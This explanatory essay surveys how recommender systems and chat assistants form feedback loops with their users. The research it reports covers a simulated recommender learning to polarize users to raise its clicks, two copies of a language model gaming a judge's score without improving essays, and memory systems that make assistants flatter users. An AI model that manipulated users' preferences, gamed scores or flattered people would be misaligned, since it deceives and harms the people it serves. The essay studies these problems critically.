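*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes how platforms choose between versions, based on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, most lasting three days to three months. Participants agreed that platforms prioritize long-term business outcomes and estimate them from these shorter tests, although a longer test sometimes reverses the result. A typical task is to predict from a week of clicks, comments and return visits how a ranking change will affect the number of daily users six months later. Managers also consider other inputs and can reject a version that wins its test.

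The measures used in individual tests fit this account. The video platform Kuaishou judged a new ranking component by time spent in the app and seven-day retention, according to *SWIM* (2026). *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test in which Pinterest measured how often people returned to items they had saved, with about 12 million users in each group.

Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbot developers may face a similar problem when they adjust a model or its standing instructions. Developers already test such changes on users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a 30-day comparison of reward models by conversation length and retention, and OpenAI took favourable A/B tests into account when it released a flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025.

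Meta's social chat models are a close match for an outer loop over a myopic learner. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its reinforcement learning optimized only the last reply to a fixed conversation history, so a reply received no reward for its effect on later turns. But Meta also tested each update on live users for seven days, measuring how regularly people engaged with the characters (breadth) and, among those who did, how much they engaged (depth). Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch raised both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Meta also switched to a different reinforcement-learning method because that method produced more engagement in these tests. User behaviour over a week therefore influenced how Meta trained a model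 to write single replies.

Some of the gain came from ordinary product improvements. For example, letting users ask for images raised breadth by 1.7%. Nie and colleagues do not report whether users' preferences changed.

The outer loop also exposed a fault in the training reward. For version 12, a reward model trained on user traffic scored the new replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time, yet depth fell by 2.9% in the live test. In response, the team capped this win rate at 65% in later versions. A live test can reveal that a reward model fails to predict engagement, but a version that increased engagement by changing what users want would still do well in the test.

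At YouTube, software now runs much of the outer loop. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes language-model agents that propose changes to a ranking model, including its reward function, and decide which ones to try on live traffic. The ranking model is not myopic, but its reward comes from behaviour within sessions. The agents select changes using slower business metrics, record the results and use them in the next round. In one case, the agents tuned four settings of the reward function using live results alone. Within two weeks they found a combination that improved results both on one part of the site and across YouTube, after engineers had failed to find one in several months.

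The agents run roughly 100 experiments a week, while human engineers run between one and ten. At YouTube, engineers still supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics. *RecHarness* (2026) describes a growing body of work on similar systems.

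## Do recommender systems that learn online close the loop?

The ranking model that YouTube's agents tune already runs inside a closed loop, as most large recommenders do. These systems differ mainly in how much of a user's later behaviour counts towards a recommendation's score, which determines whether a system can raise its scores by changing the user.

### One cycle of a large recommender

A platform with billions of videos cannot compare all of them each time a user visits. Programs called candidate generators first pick a small set, and a ranking model then puts those videos in order.

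*PLUM* (He, Heldt et al., 2025) describes a candidate generator that YouTube built from Google's Gemini language model. The model reads a log of the user's past videos, with the channel, the time and fraction watched, and the hours since the last viewing. In one set of tests, the input had room for roughly the 100 most recent videos, plus details of the user and the current video. In a process called generative retrieval, the model writes out the identifiers of videos the user is likely to click, as a chatbot writes words.

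The social network X publishes code for its ranking stage. X (2026) describes a "For You" feed that mixes posts from followed accounts with posts from strangers and ranks them all with a version of its Grok model. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, the model reads what the user has liked, answered and shared, and predicts how likely each reaction is to a new post. The feed then computes

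score(post) = Σ w_i × P(reaction i | user, post),

where w_i is the weight that X gives to reaction i. Suppose a like counted 1 and a reply counted 10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.2. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply would score 0.35 and rank higher, although fewer people like it.

Some of the reactions then become training data. YouTube's generator learns from videos that users clicked, and a hand-written reward for each click determines how often that click appears in training. The generator trains continuously on about 250 million examples a day, while the older model beside it trains on several billion.

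*AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and trains daily on clicks using reinforcement learning. In a ten-day A/B test, turning on the daily updates raised the click-through rate. A user's history can change faster than the model's weights, so a video watched this morning may affect tonight's recommendations before the model has trained on it.

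### Three designs compared

A next-click predictor estimates how likely each item is to get a reaction and shows the most likely. A contextual bandit also scores only the immediate reaction, but it uses the user's characteristics and sometimes shows an item whose estimate is uncertain, to learn more about it. A reinforcement learner scores each recommendation on both the immediate reaction and what the user does afterwards.

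| | Next-click predictor | Contextual bandit | Reinforcement learning over long-term engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | History and current context | History and current context | History and context, treated as a state that earlier recommendations helped to produce |
| Action | The items most likely to get a reaction | Usually the best-looking item, sometimes an uncertain one | The items with the highest expected total reward |
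| Measurement | Immediate reaction | Immediate reaction | Reactions over a session or longer |
| Update | Retraining on logs | After each reaction, or in batches | Retraining on logged sequences |
| Can a later gain from changing the user raise an item's score? | No | No | Yes, within the horizon |

The last row describes each learner on its own, without an outer loop.

A recommender's name is not a reliable guide to its optimization horizon. *Generative Long-term User Interest Modeling for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2026) describes a model for the Chinese delivery platform Meituan that is "long-term" only in how far back it looks in a user's history. The model predicts clicks, and it raised the click-through rate by 0.776% in a six-day test. *GEMs* (2026) likewise lets a recommender use more than a user's latest 256 interactions. Both methods use more of the user's past without lengthening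 the optimization horizon. Taobao's system uses reinforcement learning, but its reward comes from clicks, whereas the bandit in *Impatient Bandits* optimizes for long-term behaviour.

### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

The best-documented early case of the long-horizon design is a YouTube candidate generator that Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, tested on live users. REINFORCE is a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Here the credit for recommending video a_t was

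R_t = Σ γ^(t′−t) r(s_t′, a_t′), summed from t′ = t to the end of the sequence,

where r is the reward for one recommendation and γ makes later rewards count for less. A video that the user didn't click earned zero. The total covered 4 to 10 hours, so a recommendation could earn credit for what someone watched later that evening. The state s_t was a list of numbers that a neural network updated as the user's history grew.

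The model learned from logs up to a day old, and other recommenders had produced much of that data. Chen and colleagues say their learner had no real-time control of the recommender. The model still closed the loop, because each new version affected what people watched and so what the next version learned from. But its influence was diluted because it was one of many candidate generators and a separate model ranked the results.

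Learning from other systems' choices creates a bias. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with ten items, where item i pays a reward of i and the old recommender shows item i with probability (11 − i)/55, favouring the worst. A new policy that ignores this bias ends up choosing each item in proportion to its reward times how often the old system showed it. It picks items 5 and 6 most, at 13.6% each, and the best item only 4.5% of the time. The remedy is to multiply each example by

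π(a | s) / β(a | s),

the new policy's probability of choosing the item divided by the old system's. With this correction, the learner settles on item 10. The simulated user never changes, so the exercise tests for biased data and has no bearing on influence.

In live tests, the correction nearly tripled the share of nominated videos from outside the most-nominated ranks. Time spent watching did not change significantly, though people watched 0.53% more videos. A further correction, which accounted for YouTube showing a whole page of videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against adding such figures together, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test.

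The correction also limits what the system can learn about influence. To keep the estimates stable, Chen and colleagues left out two terms. One adjusts for how often users reach each state under the new policy, and the other for how the new policy would choose later recommendations. The system therefore credits each video with what followed it under the old recommenders. It could learn that a certain video tends to precede a long viewing session, but it would have trouble learning to make a first recommendation that is rewarded only if an unfamiliar series of recommendations follows. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) multiplies the ratios over several successive recommendations, which should make such sequences easier to learn, although that system also trains only on logs.

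Minmin Chen, the paper's lead author, made a stronger claim about the effect on users in a February 2019 talk. "We can really lead the users toward a different state," Chen said, according to The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019). Chen also called the system YouTube's most successful launch in two years and said it raised views across the site by nearly 1%. A YouTube spokesman disputed that ranking and said the system was meant to make recommendations more accurate by reducing a bias towards popular videos.

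The live tests support the spokesman's account of popularity bias, but they do not rule out influence. Chen's remark is ambiguous because the paper also uses "state" to mean the list of numbers that summarizes a user's history. Someone who discovers a woodworking channel and watches ten of its videos has changed state in that sense, even if they would have enjoyed woodworking all along. A longer horizon rewards such discoveries as well as changes in taste, and viewing time does not distinguish between them.

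### What platforms describe in 2025 and 2026

YouTube's newer generator is closer to a next-click predictor than to REINFORCE. It learns to reproduce clicks, weighted by a hand-written reward, so it can account for long-term effects only through that reward. When He and colleagues added the generator's candidates to the existing system, the click-through rate of a panel of recommendations rose by 0.76% for long videos and 4.96% for Shorts. YouTube's satisfaction measure rose by 0.06% for long videos and 0.39% for Shorts.

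Other platforms have put generative models at the centre of their feeds. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that generative retrieval supplies 57% of what the short-video app Kwai shows in Brazil. A new version of the retrieval system, with separate components for watch time, sharing and new videos, raised time in the app by 0.37% and the number of users who returned on the seventh day by 0.19%. *GenRec* (2026) reports that the shopping site JD fully deployed on its homepage a generative recommender trained with reinforcement learning.

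*HGenPush* (2026) describes a system that selects push notifications for the video platform Kuaishou. This extends the action link, because a notification reaches people before they open the app, while an ordinary feed can influence them only afterward. The first version of the system raised the number of daily users by 0.126%.

Taobao's search suggestions are another case of a short-sighted learner inside an outer loop. They learn from clicks, but in a 30-day test they were credited with a 3.73% rise in seven-day retention. The rise could come from better suggestions or from a stronger habit among users.

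### A simulated recommender that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a standard learning algorithm would learn to influence users in a simulation where doing so increases its reward. They define this behaviour, which they call user tampering, as a recommender manipulating a user's opinions through its suggestions as part of a policy to maximize long-term engagement.

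Their argument starts with the fact that recommenders record clicks but not the reasons for them. Two students each click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the photos. The recommender logs the same clicks for both, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A correct causal diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for each person's interests, and this variable lies on a path from the recommendation to the reward.

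In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. It sees only how many items it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked. The user has a separate probability of clicking for each source:

| Simulated user | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
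| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, their chance of clicking on left-wing items is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the chance can't exceed 0.75. Right-wing users who see left-wing items become more likely to click on right-wing items in the same way. Centrist users don't change. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media could increase polarization.

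These numbers make it possible to work out when polarizing someone pays. Showing the strong-left user nothing but left-wing items earns an average of 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose that m right-wing items are enough to reach the ceiling. Showing those first and left-wing items afterwards earns

0.1m + 0.75(30 − m).

This exceeds 12 for any m up to 16. If six items were enough, the total would be 18.6 clicks. A one-step learner that knew this user's probabilities would never start showing right-wing items, because each one would lower the expected clicks at that step by 0.3.

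Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learner, which estimates the long-run reward of each choice, and weighted future rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones. They chose the simple version of the algorithm, which provably converges towards the best policy, over the deep-learning version that industry uses. They then ran the trained policy 10,000 times on each user.

With left-wing users, the policy showed left-wing and centrist items for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing items, despite their low click rate. In the second half it switched to left-wing items and got the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrist items to the centrist user. The same phases appeared with four users who were not part of the training, and retraining produced much the same policy each time.

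A crude alternative policy earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans infer that the learner converged on an unsafe policy when a comparable safe one was available. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the alternative also unintentionally polarized its users with its random recommendations, about three in ten of which come from the opposing side.

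### Why remedies for reward tampering do not carry over

Solutions to reward tampering, in which a system raises its score by corrupting the function that computes it, may not carry over to recommenders that change their users. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that the two problems have different causal structures. In the standard model of reward tampering, the designers have a fixed goal in mind, and the system keeps an estimate of that goal and can gain by distorting the estimate. In the recommender, a click is always worth one point, but the user, who is part of the environment, changes.

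Several remedies for reward tampering assume that the hidden quantity the system is supposed to respect doesn't affect what it observes next. A recommender violates this assumption by design, because users' clicks depend on their preferences. If engineers removed all traces of users' past reactions from its input, it could not learn which recommendations work.

Another remedy that could in principle transfer is for the system to model the user's preferences at the start and earn reward for the engagement that this model predicts, whatever the user actually does. But someone who became interested in politics independently of the system would still see very little political content, which is the lock-in problem again. Kasirzadeh and Evans see progress in Carroll and colleagues' penalty for induced shifts, but say that researchers still need to learn how preferences change naturally.

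### Narrowing without a plan

A recommender can also push interests to extremes without looking ahead at all. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, write μ_t(a) for a user's interest in item a at step t and ask how far all the interests together can drift from where they began. They call the process strongly degenerate if, with probability 1,

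‖μ_t − μ_0‖ → ∞ as t → ∞,

so that the user's interests move away from their starting point without limit. In the weak form, the distance keeps reaching new extremes but may shrink in between.

The paper proves that very mild conditions are enough for the weak form when a system keeps showing the same item. Roughly, the user's interest must always have a chance of rising further when it is above some threshold and of falling further when it is below. The strong form follows if each change in interest is also bounded and the average drift at the extremes stays above some constant.

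In the simulation, the user sees five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The chance that the user clicks an item is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the user's interest in it, so the chance is 50% when μ is zero. A click adds a small amount δ to μ, and ignoring the item subtracts δ. For some items δ is negative, so clicking them makes the user less interested.

Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders. One chose items at random, and two were bandits that learned from clicks. An "oracle" had exact access to the user's current interests and showed the five items that interested the user most. An "optimal oracle" showed the items with the largest δ, which maximizes clicks in the long run. Interests drifted fastest under the optimal oracle, followed by the oracle, the two bandits and random choice. Under every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest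 interests soon narrowed to the five items that clicking reinforced most.

The bandits didn't account for how a recommendation would affect the user's later interests. They showed items with high estimated interest, the user clicked, interest rose, and the next estimate was higher. This is still preference shaping, because the change in interest raises the score. Comparing the oracles shows that drift occurs without planning, but planning makes it faster.

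The oracle made no errors about users' current interests, but those interests still drifted, so accuracy alone was no protection. Adding a little randomness to the oracle sped up the drift by uncovering items with stronger reinforcement, though larger amounts slowed it. The best remedies were continuous exploration and a growing catalogue. One bandit stopped driving interests to extremes when the number of items grew with the square root of time, and the other stopped when growth was linear, but neither oracle stopped.

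"Items" in this model can also be categories, so a growing catalogue doesn't necessarily add new items. YouTube gained more than 500 hours of video a minute in 2019, according to The New York Times, but a thousand new videos about one conspiracy theory add no new topic, and each could reinforce the same interest.

### Do the simulations assume what they find?

The main objection to this work is that someone wrote the preference change into the program. Kasirzadeh and Evans' users become more partisan because a line of code multiplies their click probabilities, and Jiang and colleagues' users move to extremes because each click pushes them there. A different rule can give the opposite answer. In the simplest version of Jiang and colleagues' model, interest follows

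μ_{t+1} = (1 + k)μ_t + b.

If k is positive, interest generally rises or falls without limit. If k is between −2 and 0, as it might be for someone who tires of hearing the same song, interest settles at −b/k however often the item appears.

*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a benign incentive. At each step, the user's attention halves and then rises by the quality of the current video. Watch time is attention multiplied by quality. At constant quality q, attention settles at 2q and watch time at 2q², so doubling the quality quadruples the watch time. A recommender with a long horizon would have more reason to show good videos than a myopic one.

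Theoretical work such as Jiang and colleagues' confirms that recommenders tend to create malicious feedback loops, but only for users who respond in the way the mathematics assumes. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024), a review, overstates this result when it says that such work "confirmed the tendency".

The simulations still have some value despite this objection. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their model of polarization is greatly simplified and say that they wanted to test what a learner would do if the potential for polarization existed. Their Q-learner had only counts of items and clicks, with no information that opposing content would polarize people or which users it would work on. It still found a first step that lowered its immediate reward but raised its reward many recommendations later. This result doesn't show whether real people would change enough within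 the horizon of a real recommender. The simulation also assumes that polarized people click more on their own side's articles, which does not follow from their opinions becoming more extreme.

### What logged data would settle it

Kasirzadeh and Evans define what a platform would have to show. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. In their simulation, one could create that world by setting the polarization factor to 1 and retraining. For a deployed system, researchers would need at least the following records:

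- **Everything shown, with its probability.** The log would have to include items that users ignored, in order, and the chance that the whole system had of showing each one. Chen and colleagues could not record these probabilities, because YouTube ran several recommenders and they did not control them all. They trained a second network to estimate them.
- **Random differences in exposure.** If people watch more politics after political recommendations, the recommender may have created the interest or merely detected it early. Randomly assigning similar users to different recommendation policies for weeks or months would separate these explanations.
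- **A measure of preferences outside the score.** Jiang and colleagues stress that interests are hidden and need a reliable proxy. Clicks on a personalized feed change whenever the feed does. Repeated surveys would help, as would occasional choices from a standard menu that the recommender did not select.
- **Old models, rewards and horizons.** Researchers would need these to repeat the training under different assumptions.

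With such data, they could estimate how recommendations change users' preferences and whether the system scores higher on the changed users. They could then train two policies on a model of those users, one with the estimated effect on preferences included and one with it set to zero. If the deployed system's recommendations matched the first policy's where the two differed, that would be evidence of exploitation, though only as reliable as the user model.

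YouTube's exploration test had part of this. It assigned 5% of users to a policy that sampled at random from the more promising candidates, and another 5% to a comparison group. Chen and colleagues report the effect on viewing time, which rose by 0.07%. Measuring users' preferences before and after would have made the experiment far more informative about influence.

Data from outside the platforms is less complete. Reason's *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (2024) reports a study in which YouTube's sidebar "forgot" a partisan viewing history within about 30 videos, but the study did not measure how viewers respond to recommendations. X's published code shows how the parts of its feed fit together. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the release less transparent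 than it seems. Earlier versions contained readable rules, including ones about Elon Musk's posts, but a trained model now controls the selection. Even with a complete copy of that model, no one could tell what its users would have wanted without it.

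## What loop does a chat assistant have, and what does memory add?

A large recommender retrains on its logs, so what people click this week affects what it shows next week. The simplest chat assistant has fixed weights and no memory, so it works only from the conversation so far.

A chat assistant without memory can still adapt within a conversation. Suppose a user asks for a cover letter and calls the first draft too stiff. The complaint becomes part of the model's input, and the second draft is looser. The user's messages are the observations, the drafts are the actions, and the growing text changes what the model does next. The loop usually lacks measurement, because nothing in the exchange scores the drafts. A new conversation starts with an empty input, so the first draft of the next letter is as stiff as before.

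### Gaming a judge without retraining

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, added a score to the conversation. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a language model, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 on a written rubric and suggested changes. Another copy, the author, rewrote the essay. They repeated this for five rounds without changing the model's weights. The researchers also hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score the drafts by the same rubric. Three of them graded each draft, without seeing the dialogue that had produced it.

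With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human graders scored the original essays about the same. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, and by the last round the human graders thought the essays were getting worse. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of scores kept improving. Another copy of the model scored each draft without seeing the dialogue, and its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the repeated exchange and not simply from using a model as the judge.

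The gap appeared when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of one model with the same context begin to misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human graders liked its later drafts better.

This experiment is weak evidence that assistants game the people they talk to, because a human user doesn't share the model's blind spots the way a copy of the model does. It does show that a model with fixed weights can raise a score without improving the work, given only the score, an instruction to improve and a few rounds. In a concurrent experiment that Pan and colleagues cite, a model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers, and the tweets became more toxic.

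A single conversation can last much longer than five rounds. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent models accept more than a million tokens of input and cites a press report of a ChatGPT conversation that ran for 300 hours. But without memory, even a loop this long ends when the user starts a new chat.

### How memory outlasts the conversation

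Persistent memory usually starts with extraction, in which a language model reads a conversation and writes down short statements about the user, such as "is vegetarian". The system stores these statements as a plain list or as a graph of connected facts. When the user returns, the system retrieves some or all of them and inserts them into the model's input.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many deployed assistants skip the selection and put the whole list into the system prompt, the standing text that comes before the user's first message. The model receives [M ‖ q], the list M and the new question q joined end to end. ChatGPT can add to the list at every turn, while Claude updates it at the end of a session.

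Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, treat memory as the assistant's belief about a user whose preferences it can't see directly. Let z_t be the user's preferences at interaction t, and o_t what the assistant observes then. The belief b_t gives a probability to each possible z_t:

b_t(z_t) ∝ p(o_t | z_t) × ∫ p(z_t | z_{t−1}) b_{t−1}(z_{t−1}) dz_{t−1}

The integral carries the previous belief forward, allowing for the chance that the user has since changed. The first factor then gives more weight to the preferences that best explain what the user has just said or done.

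For example, an assistant might be 90% confident that a user wants detailed answers rather than short ones. If the preference has a 10% chance of flipping between conversations, confidence falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% before the user writes anything. The user then asks for a shorter version. Suppose people who want short answers make this request half the time, and people who want detail make it a tenth of the time. Confidence that the user wants detail drops to 0.082 / (0.082 + 0.09), or about 48%.

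This is a running estimate of the user state. Lu and colleagues use the formula only to guide design. In their system, a trained language model writes text records, each with a claim, the evidence for it, where it applies and whether it still holds. The model can then record that an order for oat milk applies to one delivery only, or mark a taste for spicy food as "retracted".

The formula leaves out the assistant's effect on the user. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a person's next state depends partly on the system's action, but the term p(z_t | z_{t−1}) contains no action. A memory built on this formula can record that Alice has grown fond of lentils without recording that the assistant's suggestions caused the change. The assistant then caters to that preference as it would to any other.

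### MAPLE's feedback cycle

Piskala (2026), in *MAPLE*, writes out the whole cycle for an assistant that adapts to each user without changing any weights:

M —retrieves→ P —adapts→ r —feedback→ L —writes→ M

M is the memory store. P is the personalization component, which selects what is relevant and shapes the response r. L is a learning component that analyzes the user's reactions and writes the results back to M.

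In Piskala's example, a senior engineer named Sarah gives a thumbs-down to an oversimplified explanation. The learning component infers that she prefers technical depth and stores this preference. When she next asks about transformers, the neural-network design behind language models, the assistant starts with code. Marcus, a product manager new to the field, asks the same question and gets an analogy, because he asked for simpler language in earlier follow-up questions. Most of the learning happens in the background after a session ends, but a thumbs-down triggers it at once. Batch jobs also look for patterns across users, such as whether senior engineers generally prefer more detail.

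All four links are present. The assistant observes Sarah through her messages and stored profile, acts by answering, measures the result by her reaction, and updates by writing to memory. Its conclusions are stored as text, so Sarah can read, correct or delete them, which she could not do with a change to the model's weights.

Piskala tested the design on 150 synthetic users. A language model wrote ten messages for each user. The first eight revealed personal traits, and the last two asked about something unrelated. Another model judged how well the answers to the last two messages fitted the user. Answers with MAPLE averaged 4.78 out of 5, compared with 4.17 for the same kind of assistant without memory, and took into account 75% of the relevant traits, compared with 45%.

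The assistant without memory knew nothing about the users, so its 45% score suggests that generic advice often earned credit by luck. The comparison shows only that knowing something about a user beats knowing nothing. The user messages were written in advance, so no simulated user reacted to an answer. The test therefore covers observation and action, but not the feedback step that would close the loop.

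### Does memory make assistants more agreeable?

Jain and colleagues tested how context from real users affects sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a language model, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of which the forum had decided against the poster. They rewrote the stories so that any student could plausibly have asked about them, then gave them to five models with no context, with a student's chat history, or with a short memory profile distilled from that history. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

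| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

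The changes are regression estimates in percentage points, so Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in 30% of answers without a memory profile and in about 75% with one.

For three of the models, the profile had a far larger effect than the much longer history it came from. This may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may influence sycophancy more than the information about the user does. Two other results support this. Filler conversations with nothing about the student raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three models. And in the two models the researchers checked, sycophancy did not depend significantly on how accurately the model could describe the student's personality.

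Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies on US political issues, and the students rated how closely the explanations reflected their own views. Adding the chat history made no significant difference by itself, but the explanations matched a student's views more closely when the model had correctly inferred that student's politics.

The advice stories were not the students' own, and the memory profiles came from a simple method that may differ from what companies use. A language model classified the answers, agreeing with human annotators 81.5% of the time. The study measured only what the models wrote, so it can't show whether anyone's self-image or behaviour would have changed.

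### How a correction gets lost

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, looked for the step in a memory system that increases sycophancy. Their test, MIST, uses generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception. A memory system processes the conversation, and the model then answers a multiple-choice question that the misconception would lead someone to get wrong. The main score is

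P(answer is the user's error | the model answered correctly without context).

The results for GPT-5.2 compare three commercial memory systems with simply giving the model the full conversation:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

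Seeing the misconception can't explain most of the rise, because the full conversation contains it too. Bensal and colleagues trace much of the rise to extraction. Mem0 mostly extracts what the user said, so it tends to keep the user's mistake and drop any correction the assistant made.

In a variant where the assistant pushed back on the misconception instead of supporting it, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell only slightly, from 43.7% to 42.1%. Zep appears to keep some of the assistant's side of the conversation, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user also admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. When the user had been right and the model wrong, memories from Mem0 and MemOS led the model to the right moral answer about 87% of the time.

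Replacing Mem0's extraction with a short summary of both sides cut sycophancy on moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8%. Accuracy on a separate test of long-term recall rose slightly, so most of the extra sycophancy was not necessary for remembering things. The researchers warn that their summaries would work less well as histories grew and old claims contradicted new ones.

These conversations were synthetic, and each was built around a misconception. The moral questions had only two options, and crowd consensus determined which was right. The much smaller effects in science and medicine suggest that memory has less influence where a model's own knowledge is firmer.

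### The highest failure rates

The figures in *PersistBench* are more alarming, but they need careful reading. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models between 4 and 16 memories and then asked a question. In one set of cases, the memories were irrelevant, and they distorted the median model's answers 53% of the time. In another set, the question called for a neutral answer and the memories contained the user's beliefs or identity. The median model deferred to the user in 97% of these cases.

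These rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and then checked the best candidates on other models. They also drew three answers per question and counted the case as failed if any was bad, so a score of 97% means that between 69% and 97% of single answers were bad. The lower figure applies if every case was equally likely to produce a bad answer, and the higher one if each case produced either three bad answers or none. For a score of 53%, the range is 22% to 53%.

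The memories seem to cause much of the failure. Disabling them substantially reduced sycophancy, and replacing them with memories from other cases cut the first kind of failure by a factor of 2 to 12. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 4% of the irrelevant-memory cases and 59% of the sycophancy cases.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a filter that passed on only memories closely related to the question. The strictest setting cut the average sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14%, and irrelevant memories stopped causing failures. But models then failed in 97% of cases where a memory would have helped, up from 20%.

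### Memories that go out of date

An assistant that tailors its influence to a person needs a good estimate of that person, and current estimates are often wrong. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates users whose preferences change after events in their lives. One user likes Socratic discussion, in which the assistant mostly asks questions. She then becomes a chief executive and prefers direct advice. She tells the assistant about the new job but not the new preference. Later, she asks for advice on whether being liked matters more than being respected. If the assistant responds with more questions, it has remembered what she said but misjudged what she wants now.

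The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversation. For each question, a model must choose from five replies the one that fits the user's current preference. When the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, and ten models did worse than random guessing. Scores are low partly because the benchmark includes only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the conversation history.

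If errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options, 25% of them would land on the outdated preference. The share was higher for all 25 models, but it averaged only 29.2%. Models were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Models consistently favor outdated preferences, but this explains only a small part of their low scores.

In a smaller test, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the conversations relevant to each question. The models scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. The models had failed to infer the change even when given the evidence for it. Mem0 didn't help either. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% on changed preferences with Mem0, against 19.3% with the full history.

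To make the changes realistic, the researchers surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks about related preferences before and after events the participants had planned. Large shifts in several of those preferences followed about 17.5% of the events. An assistant would therefore have to notice many preference changes that it didn't cause.

These errors limit how precisely an assistant can influence a particular person. They can also lead the assistant to hold someone to a preference they have outgrown. This resembles the reward lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe, but the cause is poor observation rather than a fixed reward. But the errors offer little protection against flattery, since the models in Jain and colleagues' study did not need an accurate picture of a student's personality to take the student's side.

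### Assistants that act first

A conventional assistant waits for a message. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, which its announcement, *Introducing dots*, calls "always-on agents". The Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says each dot has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. It learns continuously from feedback, and it learns more about a person's preferences, way of thinking and standards the more they work with it.

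A chatbot receives what its user types, but an agent connected to email, calendars and shops can also observe what the user does, act on their behalf and choose when to contact them. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that dots "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a dot detects that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. In another, it finds an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal.

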